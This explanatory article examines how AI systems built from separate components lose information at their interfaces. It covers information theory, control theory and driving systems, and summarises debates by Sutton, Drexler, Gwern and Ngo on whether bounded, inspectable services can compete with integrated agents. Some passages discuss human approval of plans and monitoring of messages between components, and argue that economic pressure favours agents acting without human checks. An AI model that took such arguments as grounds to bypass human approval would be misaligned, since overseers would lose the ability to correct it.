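# Information loss and coordination overhead between AI components

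## What can go wrong when one AI component hands work to another?

Many AI systems consist of several parts that pass work to one another. A dictation service may use one model to turn sound into words and another to add punctuation. A driving system may detect the objects around the car and then plan a path between them. A component is a part that developers build, train or call separately. It can be a model, an ordinary software tool, or an agent (a model that acts in a loop, for instance by running a program, reading the result and trying again). An interface is the point where one component hands work to another, along with the format it uses. The message is whatever crosses the interface, such as text, a label, a plan, a list of detected objects or a block of numbers.

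A pipeline, which speech researchers call a cascade, is a fixed chain of separately trained components. "Compound system" is a broader term for any system that combines several model calls, tools or agents to do one task, even if the order of the calls changes from task to task. By contrast, an end-to-end model is a single network trained on the final objective, from raw input to final output. For example, an end-to-end speech translator turns French speech into English text without developers specifying the steps in between.

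A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a word or a piece of one, and providers charge by the token. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next token. Beyond that text, the model has only what it learned in training.

Splitting a system into small components lets developers test each one on its own, replace it without disturbing the rest, send easy work to a cheap model and run several components at once. People can also read what the components pass to each other, if it is text. The drawbacks are harder to notice, because every component may do its job well while the whole system does worse than a single model would have.

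### A bug report, a plan and an edit

Suppose a company uses two language models to repair its software. One, the planner, reads a long bug report and writes a short plan. The other, the executor, edits the code from the plan without seeing the report.

A planner reads a forty-comment bug report about a program that crashes when a customer exports an old invoice. One user points out that only invoices from before a certain year cause the crash, because the program stored their dates in a different format. An engineer later warns that nobody should change the function that reads dates, because the payroll system depends on its exact behaviour. The planner writes five lines of instructions for the executor, telling it to make the date reader accept both formats but leaving out the warning. The executor makes the change competently, which fixes exports but breaks payroll.

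The executor made no mistake that it could have detected from its own context. The warning was in the report but not in the plan, and no skill in editing code could recover it from those five lines. This is information loss, a drop in what a component can know about the right answer because it sees the message instead of the original input. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, formalizes this. But a short message can keep everything that matters. The executor would have got the repair right if the plan had said "Convert the old dates inside the export code and leave the date reader alone", which is about as brief as the original.

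Information is also lost if the report leaves two causes open and the planner decides between them early, writing down only the more likely one. If a later test result fits the other cause, the executor has no record that the report had left it open.

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor makes it harder to train the pair to do better next time. The developers have trained the planner to write plans like those of experienced programmers, and the executor to carry out plans faithfully. Both score well, but payroll is still broken. The developers care about whether the repaired program works, and neither component learned from that. In an end-to-end model, the error at the output produces gradients, numerical signals that show how to adjust every parameter in the network, including those that read the input. The written plan blocks gradients because it consists of separate word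 choices, which gradients cannot ordinarily pass through. The planner therefore gets no signal from the failed payroll test that the missing sentence was the one that mattered.

The handoff also takes time and tokens. Suppose the report is 8,000 tokens long and the relevant code 5,000 (invented figures, but the arithmetic is typical). A single model reads 13,000 tokens before its first edit. If the work is split, the planner reads the same 13,000 and writes a 300-token plan, then the executor reads the plan and the code, for a total of 18,600 tokens before the first edit, or 43 percent more. If the executor asks a question, the planner may have to reread the report to answer it while the executor waits. This kind of communication is called coordination overhead. Splitting the work can still be worthwhile, because an executor that needs fifty rounds of editing and testing carries a short plan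 through all of them, where a single model would carry the whole report.

Finally, the company may insist that an engineer approve each plan before the code changes. The plan then has to be in English and short enough for a busy engineer to check. Inside the planner, the interpretation of the report is stored as large arrays of numbers, which can hold many half-supported guesses at once and could in principle go straight to the executor. An engineer couldn't read them, so requiring a readable plan rules out some messages that might serve the executor better. The missing warning is a different problem, because a slightly longer English plan would have included it. The readability requirement is responsible only for the gap between the best plan a person can follow and the best message the executor could use.

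### Why people disagree about the size of these costs

If information loss and coordination overhead are large and stay large, developers will be drawn towards single integrated systems, whose inner workings are difficult to inspect. If they are small, or shrink with better design, systems made of bounded, separately tested parts can compete, and people keep more places to inspect and intervene. Writers on AI were debating this before anyone built teams of agents from large language models. Four texts come up repeatedly, and each relies on a premise about interfaces, often an unstated one.

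Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued from 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In 1997, a program using massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, dismaying researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat entrants that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that its benefits later plateau and that it even gets in the way of further progress.

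Sutton says that human knowledge tends to complicate methods and make them less able to use more computation. He never mentions interfaces, but a hand-designed interface is also built-in human knowledge. Somebody decided that repairing software divides into planning and editing, and that the planner should pass the executor a few lines of English. On that reading, the split would help today and hold the system back later. But Sutton also recommends building in only the methods by which a system can find structure for itself, and a division of labour that a system learned through training would seem to fit that advice.

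K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task such as translation or engineering design. One of these services develops new services, so the collection as a whole can become arbitrarily general. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS) and contrasts it with a single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world.

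Drexler's premise is that the parts of a large task need little from one another. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations in parallel because these fields hardly depend on each other, and he sees little benefit in merging the daily work either: "Both information flow and knowledge naturally cluster in real-world task structures." Whoever coordinates a chemical plant needs only a limited share of what the specialists know, so a modest message is enough. Whether that holds for the bug report depends on whether the component editing the code keeps needing what the component reading the report saw.

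Drexler accepts that end-to-end training is powerful within a bounded task, but questions what it would mean to train one undifferentiated system end to end on conversation, driving and AI research together. A broadly trained component may also learn things that the final task would rarely teach. For example, children chase balls more often on playgrounds than on roads, so a self-driving car could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on more than driving.

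Drexler even counts one of the losses as an advantage. A component cannot pass on information that it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded", so he argues that designers can control a system by deciding what each component may know and relying on that limit throughout. The executor missed the payroll warning for the same reason. His proposal does not require people to be able to read every message. He expects the inner workings of components to stay opaque, but thinks developers can still shape and monitor what flows between them. He also allows that distinct components may be deeply integrated in their internal representations. One of his examples is a translation network in which a managing part sends sentence fragments to a few of thousands of small "experts", which developed their specialities during training without a designer assigning them.

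In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compares Tool AIs, which only classify, predict or advise and leave a person to act, with Agent AIs, which act themselves. Gwern expects Agent AIs to outcompete Tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. By Amdahl's law, if a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and nobody can speed it up, the whole process can never run more than 1/*f* times as fast, however fast the other steps become. A trading algorithm that spends half its time waiting for a human overseer can at most double its speed. The same limit applies to an executor waiting for an engineer to approve the plan.

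Gwern's other economic point is about what a system learns to do well. People want to reach their destination, and good advice about the route is a stand-in for that, which Gwern calls a "surrogate" loss function (a loss function is the score that training tries to reduce). A planner has the same problem if its training rewards plans that look right.

Gwern argues that there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers, and that an algorithm can do more when it can model and control more of them. Neural networks that can choose which parts of an input to look at again translate better than those that cannot. If the argument also applies to AI components, a fixed interface between them takes away choices that a learning system could have used. The executor that receives a five-line plan, for instance, cannot go back to comment seventeen.

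Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an Agent AI can match any Tool AI and sometimes beat it, because it can always decline to act, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. By the same argument, a system free to choose its own messages could always settle on the designer's format, so it would never need to do worse. This also requires enough data, which may be a demanding condition, since Gwern concedes that more flexible systems are harder to build, can need more data and may take far more computation to train.

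Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, is the only one of the four to state a premise about interfaces outright. He wrote *Comments on CAIS* (2019) after a series of conversations with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the idea that AI services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system surpasses humans at nearly everything, but he doubts that services will remain the strongest design. He argues that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly, and gives writing the post as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind almost throughout. That impression drew on conversations, essays and wide background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He does not see how one service could hold that understanding and hand it to another that writes the essay.

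Ngo accepts modularity itself but concludes that if people must specify, or even just understand, each module's role and how the modules connect, the result "will be very uncompetitive" with a system that learns those things without constraint. He argues that "we aren't smart enough to understand how the best cognitive structures or representations work", and cites end-to-end training and learned representations, which were already beating hand-made alternatives on fairly simple tasks. Drexler cannot avoid this problem by dropping the requirement that each service perform a specific, known task. Ngo observes that each lobe of the human brain would then count as a service, and the combination could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

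Ngo adds that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so services that need similar abilities might be more efficient to merge. A person or system also has to combine the services for each new job. An overseer that does this well would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow plans over long periods, and Ngo is unsure it would stay bounded. He guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether an overseer built that way could perform as well as an undivided one.

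## When does splitting a system lose information, and when does it lose nothing?

The data processing inequality is the general rule behind the lost payroll warning in the bug-report example. Let Y be the right answer (here, the correct repair), C the context (everything the planner read) and M the message. The planner produces M from C by a procedure g, written M = g(C). The procedure can be random, as when a language model samples its words, provided that the randomness is unrelated to Y.

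Mutual information, I(Y;C), is the amount by which seeing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty, usually in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. So I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing C. Suppose an engineer initially thinks that changing the date reader and converting dates in the export code are equally likely to be the right repair. That is one bit of uncertainty. The full report shows which repair is right, so it carries one bit about Y. A plan that describes the crash but omits the payroll warning leaves the two repairs equally likely, so it carries zero bits about this choice, whatever else it contains.

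### The inequality and its proof

To prove that I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), we can write the total information that C and M give about Y as either I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) or I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M), where the bar means "for a reader who already has". M comes from C, so it adds nothing for a reader who has C, and I(Y;M|C) is zero. Therefore I(Y;C) − I(Y;M) = I(Y;C|M). Mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds. I(Y;C|M) is also the exact size of the loss, which is what someone who has only the message could still learn about Y from the context.

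Developers usually care about errors rather than bits, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives an even simpler argument for errors. Someone who has C can run g on it to reproduce M, then apply the best possible predictor that sees only M. Their answers will be right exactly as often as that predictor's, and they may be able to do better by using C directly. The smallest achievable error from C is therefore never larger than the smallest achievable error from M.

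This holds however clever g is, but only if any extra information is added to both sides of the comparison. If the executor also sees something the planner never saw, such as the output of a failed test, the message plus the test output may well beat the planner's context alone. The theorem only guarantees that the context plus the test output would be at least as good as the message plus the test output.

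*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) measures the loss in tasks where it can be calculated. In one task, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered, another knows which connector the warehouse delivered, and the team has to say whether they match. If there are two equally likely types, each agent correctly reports a 50 percent chance of a match, but the two reports together give no information about whether the connectors match, so the entire bit is lost. In a version that also included capacities and temperatures, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60.

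A second task varied the theoretical loss over nine settings. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, the measured penalty for sending probabilities instead of facts stayed within 0.020 nats of the prediction (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A smaller Qwen model deviated more because it also made mistakes in estimating and reading. The measurements could match the theory this closely because the tasks are synthetic and have known probabilities, which nobody has for real bug reports.

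### Deciding too early

A planner that records only the likelier of two causes makes an early decision, and a little arithmetic shows how much that can cost. Consider a doctor dictating a dose. The speech recogniser gives "fifteen milligrams" a probability of 0.55 and "fifty milligrams" 0.45. A few sentences later the doctor describes the tablets, and that description has a probability of 0.9 if the dose is fifty and 0.1 if it is fifteen. Assume that the description is independent of how the disputed word sounded, once the true dose is fixed. Then Bayes' rule says to multiply:

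- fifteen: 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055
- fifty: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405

The probability of "fifty" is now 0.405 / 0.460, or 0.88. But a pipeline that passes on only the most likely transcript has already sent "fifteen". A later component may detect that the description of the tablets is odd, but it cannot determine from the transcript whether the recogniser was nearly certain of "fifteen" or nearly chose another word.

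Over many dictations like this one, where later evidence points to the true dose nine times in ten, a pipeline that sticks with the recogniser's first choice is right 55 percent of the time. A system that combines the two sources is right 90 percent of the time. Its components are no more accurate than the pipeline's, and the only difference is that it waits for the later evidence before deciding.

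Speech engineers usually fix this by passing on the alternatives with their scores. An n-best list contains the n most likely transcripts. A lattice stores the alternatives as a graph whose branches share common words, so ten doubtful words with two readings each need twenty branches instead of 1,024 separate transcripts. In the doctor's case, a list of two would have been enough. The scores matter too. If the later evidence had favoured fifty by only 0.52 to 0.48, fifteen would still have been more likely overall, by 0.264 to 0.234, but a component that received both transcripts without scores would have switched to the wrong one.

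Scores are enough here only because the sound and the description are independent once the dose is fixed. Chu and Shen's monitoring task has the same structure. Three agents each see a private sensor reading of a machine's state, which is 70 percent reliable, and all three see the same inspection. Pooling their probabilities, with a correction to count the inspection only once, reproduced the exact answer for all 32 patterns of evidence. The connectors are different because half of the evidence can't be interpreted without the other half, so no score that an agent computes alone can replace it.

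### Ten stages in a row

Errors accumulate across the stages of a pipeline. If each of ten stages is right 95 percent of the time, their errors are independent and no stage can correct an earlier one, the whole pipeline is right about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). For the whole pipeline to be right 95 percent of the time, each stage would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time.

That calculation depends heavily on the "no repair" assumption. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) models this with a carry coefficient, the fraction of an unrepaired discrepancy that persists into the next step. With a coefficient of 1, an early mistake reaches step ten at full size, while with 0.5 it shrinks to about a thousandth. A wrong edit to a file that every agent shares has a coefficient close to 1. A misread search result may be closer to 0.5 if the agents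 keep checking the world and later observations correct them.

Redundancy can reverse the decay. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) studies trees of agents in which each agent takes a majority vote over the yes-or-no messages it receives. With three independent messages, each only slightly better than chance, the vote multiplies the small edge over chance by about 1.5. Transmission errors multiply that edge by 1 − 2f, where f is the chance that a message arrives flipped. So if f is below 1/6, each layer strengthens a weak signal, and if f is above 1/6, a deep enough tree ends up guessing. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the gain from voting. The 0.60 figure is therefore right for a chain without checks, but it doesn't apply to systems with many parts in general.

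### Messages that lose nothing

The loss is zero exactly when I(Y;C|M) = 0, meaning that someone who has the message would learn nothing more about the answer from the context. Statisticians call such a message a sufficient statistic. If Y is the bias of a coin and C is a record of a hundred tosses, the number of heads is sufficient and the order of the tosses is irrelevant. The order would matter if the question were whether somebody swapped the coin halfway through. Likewise, a transcript may contain everything relevant to which medicine a patient takes but not enough to tell whether the patient was joking.

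Whether a message is sufficient depends on both the question and the receiver. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, a message only has to supply what the receiver needs for its next action and can't already see. The executor has the code, so the plan needn't repeat it.

But the sender may not know the question. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent holds a manual of yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry the team needs. If the first agent has to speak first, it must send the whole manual, which takes 64 bits for 64 entries. If the other agent asks first, six bits identify the entry and one bit answers. With messages capped at 64 tokens, asking first gave the right answer in all 100 cases, while sending as much of the manual as fit gave it in 74. But for manuals of up to 64 entries, asking first had no advantage when the sender wrote the manual in a compact hexadecimal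 code, because then all of it fit. A planner that writes its plan before the executor has run into any difficulty is in roughly the same position as the agent with the manual that has to speak first.

A message can also lose information without causing any errors at first. Suppose a forecaster's records imply a 90 percent chance of rain on some days and 70 percent on others, and she reports only "rain likely". The best guess is rain in both cases, so relying on the report alone causes no extra mistakes. The loss matters when a second piece of evidence arrives and the listener can't weigh it against the probability she left out. The doctor's dictation has the same problem, which explains why an interface can pass every test on its own and then fail when someone adds a component that brings new evidence.

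Reports of the same length can differ greatly in what they let a coordinator do. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, describe a service centre that can handle eleven of its twelve appointments and needs one outside provider for the twelfth. A specialist limited to a one-bit report can say whether a particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. A yes to the first question completes the plan, while a yes to the second shows that a plan exists but leaves someone to look up the provider's name in the record. Ao and colleagues prove that a coordinator can safely stop reading exactly when some single action is correct in every situation the reports leave open. This condition is weaker than sufficiency, since the coordinator doesn't need to know which of those situations is real.

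### Two theorems that make splitting safe

Communications engineering and control theory both have proofs that a particular split loses nothing. Claude Shannon proved the first in 1948. Sending data over a noisy line involves two jobs: removing redundancy that wastes capacity, and adding redundancy that protects against noise. Each job undoes some of the other's work, but Shannon showed that two teams can do as well as one if they agree on plain bits as the interface.

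Suppose a source emits ones 10 percent of the time and zeros otherwise, which makes its entropy about 0.47 bits per symbol. The line that carries its output flips 5 percent of the bits, so its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, is about 0.71 bits per use. One team can compress 1,000 symbols into about 470 bits without knowing the line's error rate, and another can protect those bits with a code that takes about 660 uses of the line without knowing what they represent. No joint design could send the symbols reliably in appreciably fewer uses. This result comes from Shannon's separation theorem, which needs long blocks of data, so the guarantee weakens when delay matters. The theorem also doesn't hold in general for networks with several senders.

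Control engineers have a similar result for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) systems, in which the state changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost grows with the square of the deviation and of the control effort. One component, the Kalman filter, turns all the sensor readings so far into a best estimate of the state. The other multiplies that estimate by a gain to set the control input. An engineer can design the second component as if the estimate were exact, and the pair will still do as well as any controller that reads the raw sensor history. This works because the expected cost splits into a part that depends on the estimate and a part that comes from the estimation error. The filter accounts for every control input, so the inputs don't affect the error.

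The estimate alone is a sufficient message here because the cost is quadratic. If the cost jumps at some point, as it does at the edge of a cliff, the message must also include the uncertainty. A driver told "two metres from the edge" needs to know whether that is accurate to ten centimetres or to three metres.

### Teams, and Witsenhausen's counterexample

In both theorems, the first component can pass everything useful it has across the interface. The economists Jacob Marschak, in 1955, and Roy Radner, in 1962, developed team theory for groups whose members can't do this. Team members want the same outcome but observe different things, and each follows a rule for acting on what they observe. The loss from decentralisation is the difference between the team's best possible result if everyone saw everything and its best possible result with separate rules.

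Suppose two depots each have one van, each van is independently free with probability one half, and a customer needs exactly one van. A dispatcher who sees both depots succeeds unless neither van is free, which is three times out of four. Two depot managers who can't talk succeed at most half the time. If each manager sends her van whenever it is free, they sometimes send two, and if one manager always holds back, the only free van sometimes stays idle. The decentralisation loss is therefore a quarter. The first manager can remove this loss with one bit, by telling the second whether her van is going.

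Radner showed that the best rules are linear when the cost is quadratic, the observations are Gaussian and no member's action affects what another sees. Under a linear rule, each member's action is a fixed multiple of what they observe, plus perhaps a constant. In 1968 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed that the best rules can be nonlinear once the first member's action changes what the second sees.

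Witsenhausen's example has a random starting state with standard deviation σ. The first controller observes the state exactly and can shift it, but a shift of size u adds a penalty of k²u². The second controller can then subtract any amount without penalty, but it observes the shifted state only through noise with a standard deviation of 1. The final penalty is the square of whatever remains.

Grover, Park and Sahai (2010), in *The finite-dimensional Witsenhausen counterexample*, give figures for k = 0.01 and σ = 500. If the first controller does nothing, noise limits the second and the total cost is about 1. If the first controller cancels the whole state, the average cost is 25. The best linear rules have a total cost close to 1. But if the first controller only moves the state to the nearest point on a grid whose points are about 9.92 apart, its cost is about 0.0008. The second controller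 then rounds its noisy reading to the nearest grid point, which is almost always the right one, and subtracts it exactly. The total cost is about 0.0009, less than a thousandth of the cost of the best linear rules, and Grover and colleagues prove that no strategy can get below about 0.0003.

The first controller's nudge moves the state and also signals to the second where the state is. If the first could send the second the exact state, the cost would be zero, so the entire cost comes from the missing interface between them. When the second controller follows a linear rule, the best rule for the first is also linear, and vice versa. An engineer who starts from linear rules and optimizes each controller in turn will therefore never find the grid.

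In Witsenhausen's counterexample, linear rules are suboptimal only for some parameter values. Lu and Li (2026) claim to have found the exact boundary in a preprint, *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*. By their account, linear rules are always best for σ up to one half. Above that, they are best only if k exceeds a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. Witsenhausen's own illustration used σ = 5 and k = 0.2, far below the threshold of about 1.98 for that σ. Lu and Li also cite an older proof by Yu-Chi Ho and K.-C. Chu that linear rules are optimal when information is "partially nested", which roughly means that whoever sees the effects of an earlier action also has the information on which it was based. For a planner and an executor, the analogous practice would be to hand over the evidence together with the plan.

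### Real models are not ideal predictors

The comparisons so far assume that the context and the message are each used as well as possible. Ao and colleagues divide the risk of a wrong decision into the lowest risk the available information allows and the excess from using that information badly. Shortening the context to a message cannot lower the first term, but it may lower the second, which the inequality does not cover. The total risk can therefore rise or fall.

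*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces Shannon's measure with one that counts only the information a limited family of predictors can extract. By Shannon's measure, an opponent's encrypted messages contain as much information about their plans as the decrypted text does, because unlimited computation could break the code. For a reader who can't break it, the messages contain almost none. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although it adds none in Shannon's sense, so the data processing inequality fails for limited readers. A planner that reads forty comments and writes down the one constraint that matters does something similar on a smaller scale.

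Tran and Kiela apply the idea to long contexts, which language models often use imperfectly. They treat the model as working from a degraded version of C, in which some material is effectively missing or harder to pick out. More degradation can never help an ideal reader. But the proof that C beats M doesn't show that the degraded context also beats M, because the pipeline made M from C itself. A good summary can then carry more information about the answer than the single model takes in. In their experiments, the pipeline clearly outperformed the single agent only when they corrupted the context heavily.

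However, if the summariser is the same model, reads the same long context in one pass and loses the same material, it makes M from the degraded context. The inequality then applies again, so the summary can't contain what the model failed to take in. For the summary to hold more, the reading has to differ, for example because the planner reads the report in sections, takes several passes or is a stronger model. Otherwise, any gain has to come from usability, as with decryption, because the second reader finds a short text easier to act on.

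Liu and colleagues note that a single central reader would always have the information advantage if context length were unlimited. But a model with a 200,000-token context can read at most a hundred reports of 2,000 tokens each, and beyond that the reports have to be condensed.

Xie and colleagues compared giving an executor, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full context with sending it a short message. On ContextBench, which tests finding the right code context, the executor made the right choice in 63 percent of steps with only its local view, 29 percent with the full context added, and 78 percent with a short message from a larger model. The full context made the executor much worse, though extra information could not hurt an ideal reader. Some of the gain from the message came from the larger sender. When the sender was the same 9-billion-parameter model, the score was 57 percent,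 still far better than with the full context but worse than with no message. On ToolSandbox, which tests using software tools, the full context did no harm (90 percent, against 89 without it), but the larger model's messages cut the score to 65 percent.

A message that keeps all the relevant information can still lead to errors if the reader's ability to use it is limited. Xie and colleagues construct a task in which an executor makes no errors from the raw context but is wrong almost half the time from a shorter message, which preserves everything relevant in a form the executor can't use. Chu and Shen saw a mild version of this problem with a manual of 1,024 entries. The 27-billion-parameter model received the complete table and gave the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When it had eight times as many tokens for reasoning, it got all 25 right from the same messages.

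## Why can separately built components not be trained as one, and what does that cost?

When a component makes poor use of the messages it receives, an obvious remedy is to train it together with the sender, so that the sender learns to send what the receiver can use. Within a single neural network, gradients already make this kind of joint training possible. Each gradient is the rate at which the final error changes as one parameter (an adjustable number) increases, and training moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

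The chain rule of calculus carries this calculation back from one component into another. Take two components with one adjustable number each. The upstream one multiplies its input x by a to make the message m, and the downstream one multiplies m by b to make the answer y. If x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the message is 6 and the answer is 3. The right answer is 4, so the squared error is 1. To see how a should change, multiply three rates:

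- the error changes by 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 per unit of the answer
- the answer changes by b = 0.5 per unit of the message
- the message changes by x = 2 per unit of a

The product is −2, so raising a by 0.01 should lower the error by about 0.02, and it does (from 1 to 0.9801). The 0.5 comes from inside the downstream component. Without it, nobody could tell whether to raise or lower the message, because a negative b would reverse the direction.

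### Where the chain breaks

Now suppose the upstream component rounds its message to a whole number. If a rises to 3.01, the unrounded message rises to 6.02, but the component still sends 6 and the error stays the same. The gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change a. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) found the same problem with a 55-step rounding function. An update rule that doesn't follow the true gradient still solved the task, but the paper's guarantee that the rule works covers only a single layer.

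Written plans and labels block gradients because a small change to the sender's parameters usually doesn't change the text it sends. A planner may give "reader" a probability of 60 percent and "exporter" 40 percent, but it sends only one of those words. If a small parameter change shifted the probabilities to 61 and 39 percent, the executor would usually receive the same word.

The chain also breaks if the executor is a commercial model that developers reach through an API, a channel for sending requests to a program on someone else's computers. The middle rate exists, but the provider doesn't share it. Developers only get text back, so they can't calculate how the answer would change if the message were slightly different.

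Many tools have no useful derivative. Changing one character of a program can make a passing test fail, while changing another has no effect, so the test results provide no gradient to follow. Developers can still try variants without gradients and keep those that score best, but this usually takes many trials.

Even two ordinary neural networks may be impractical to train together. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, point out that the networks may run on incompatible software, or their training data may be stored in different data centres. One may need retraining every few hours while the other is too large to retrain that often. An upstream model can have hundreds of downstream users, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each one's errors.

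### Better parts, worse system

Developers who can't train components on the final result train each one on its own measure. For speech recognisers this is usually the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In a 200-word dictation, writing "fifteen" for "fifty" milligrams adds half a percentage point, the same as writing "a" for "the". A new version that corrected two articles but got one dose wrong would score better.

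Wu and colleagues call an upgrade a self-defeating improvement when it makes one component better by its own measure but makes a downstream component worse, even after developers retrain the downstream component on the upgraded component's messages. Without retraining, the downstream component might do worse only because it hadn't yet adapted to the new messages.

Wu and colleagues measured a case in which a more accurate upstream model made the final output worse. Their system finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. The upstream model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. Software converts disparities into distances, and detectors then draw three-dimensional boxes around the objects. The old disparity model was trained to minimize errors in distance. The new one was trained to minimize errors in disparity, the measure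 used to grade both models, and its average error was 1.21, down from 1.28. But a car detector called Point-RCNN, even after retraining, dropped from 39.91 to 38.75 in average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the real objects without false alarms. A different car detector also lost about a point.

Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, which probably explains the result. With a camera constant of 400, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. When disparity is graded, a one-pixel error counts the same for both points. But reading 39 instead of 40 puts the near point 26 centimetres too far away, while reading 7 instead of 8 puts the distant point 7 metres too far away. The new model was better within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2, but worse at longer distances, where most of the cars were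 and the error rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2.

Pedestrian detection failed for a different reason. Wu and colleagues graded it only within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better, yet Point-RCNN's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. They suspected that the distant pedestrians in its training data had become noisier, making a pedestrian's shape harder to learn. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.20 with the new disparity model and 30.53 with the old one. The better disparities could therefore help this detector, but only after the researchers had worked out why they hurt it and changed its training data.

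Credit assignment means finding out which component is responsible for a final result and how each one should change. In a single network, the chain rule does this for every parameter at once. In a pipeline, engineers often replace one component's output with the correct answer and measure how much the final score improves. When Wu and colleagues supplied the true disparities, Point-RCNN's score for cars rose from 39.91 to 68.06, so imperfect disparities had lowered it by about 28 points. This test shows how much a perfect component would help, but not which kinds of error to reduce first, and the new disparity model reduced the wrong ones.

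Downstream developers may also have adjusted their component to an upstream fault. If a distance estimator reads 10 percent too long, the planner's developers may subtract 10 percent. When someone later repairs the estimator, the planner will underestimate every distance until someone removes the subtraction. Engineers call a stack of such patches a correction cascade. Retraining the downstream component doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues construct an example in which a model combines two classifiers that make different mistakes. An upgrade to one classifier makes its outputs identical to the other's, so the retrained model has only one set of predictions to work with and performs worse. They trace such effects to entanglement between models, which D. Sculley and colleagues had summed up in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything".

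### What joint training changed in self-driving cars

Developers have built automated driving systems both as chains of separate modules and as single networks, which provides some evidence about what joint training recovers. In a chain, perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the surroundings, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses a path. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, report that modular designs are still the most common, with more and more AI inside the modules.

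Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a perception module typically passes on a box and a class label for each object and omits the context of the scene. A box labelled "pedestrian" gives the person's position and size but not that they are looking at a phone. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which perception finds similar stretches of free road. One is a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane. In the other, school has just finished, a school bus is waiting, and children may step out from between parked cars. A planner that receives only the map of free space can't tell which scene calls for a lower speed.

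Because prediction modules are developed separately, researchers often train and compare them on clean recorded tracks, without the mistakes perception would make, and grade them on prediction accuracy alone. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, warn that a better prediction module doesn't necessarily make the whole vehicle drive better.

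Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, connected modules for detection, tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning in one network, UniAD, organized around the final plan. People can still inspect the detections and maps, but the modules pass each other queries, which are learned lists of numbers that represent things such as a vehicle or a piece of the map. They explain in their supplement, *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), that the forecasting module reads these queries and a dense set of features from the whole scene, where a conventional module would read boxes. Gradients can pass through the queries, so errors in the plan can change what the detector learns.

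*DualAD* (2024) describes a later system that its developers built into UniAD and a similar network. It reports that end-to-end training slightly lowered perception scores, as it had in UniAD, because the training concentrated on prediction and planning. In a pipeline, a perception team would have rejected that change as a regression.

The early evidence for UniAD has a serious limitation. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD's developers had validated it only in open-loop tests, which compare the planned path with what a human driver did in a recording. These tests don't show how the system handles the consequences of its own mistakes, because its actions don't change what the car sees next, as they would in a closed-loop test.

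*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a closed-loop ablation, an experiment that changes one part at a time. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. UniAD scored 45.12. Its planning head, the last part of the network, compresses the whole scene into a single query. Training this head to score possible speeds against several criteria lowered the driving score to 40.50. Using the same training objective with a new head that gave each criterion its own query raised the score to 59.44.

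A network can have working gradients throughout and still lose information at a narrow interface that its designers chose. The size of this effect is less clear, because some of UniAD's weakness came from how it represented its plan. When UniAD kept its original head but predicted the path and the speed separately, its score rose to 56.44, most of the way to the new head's result.

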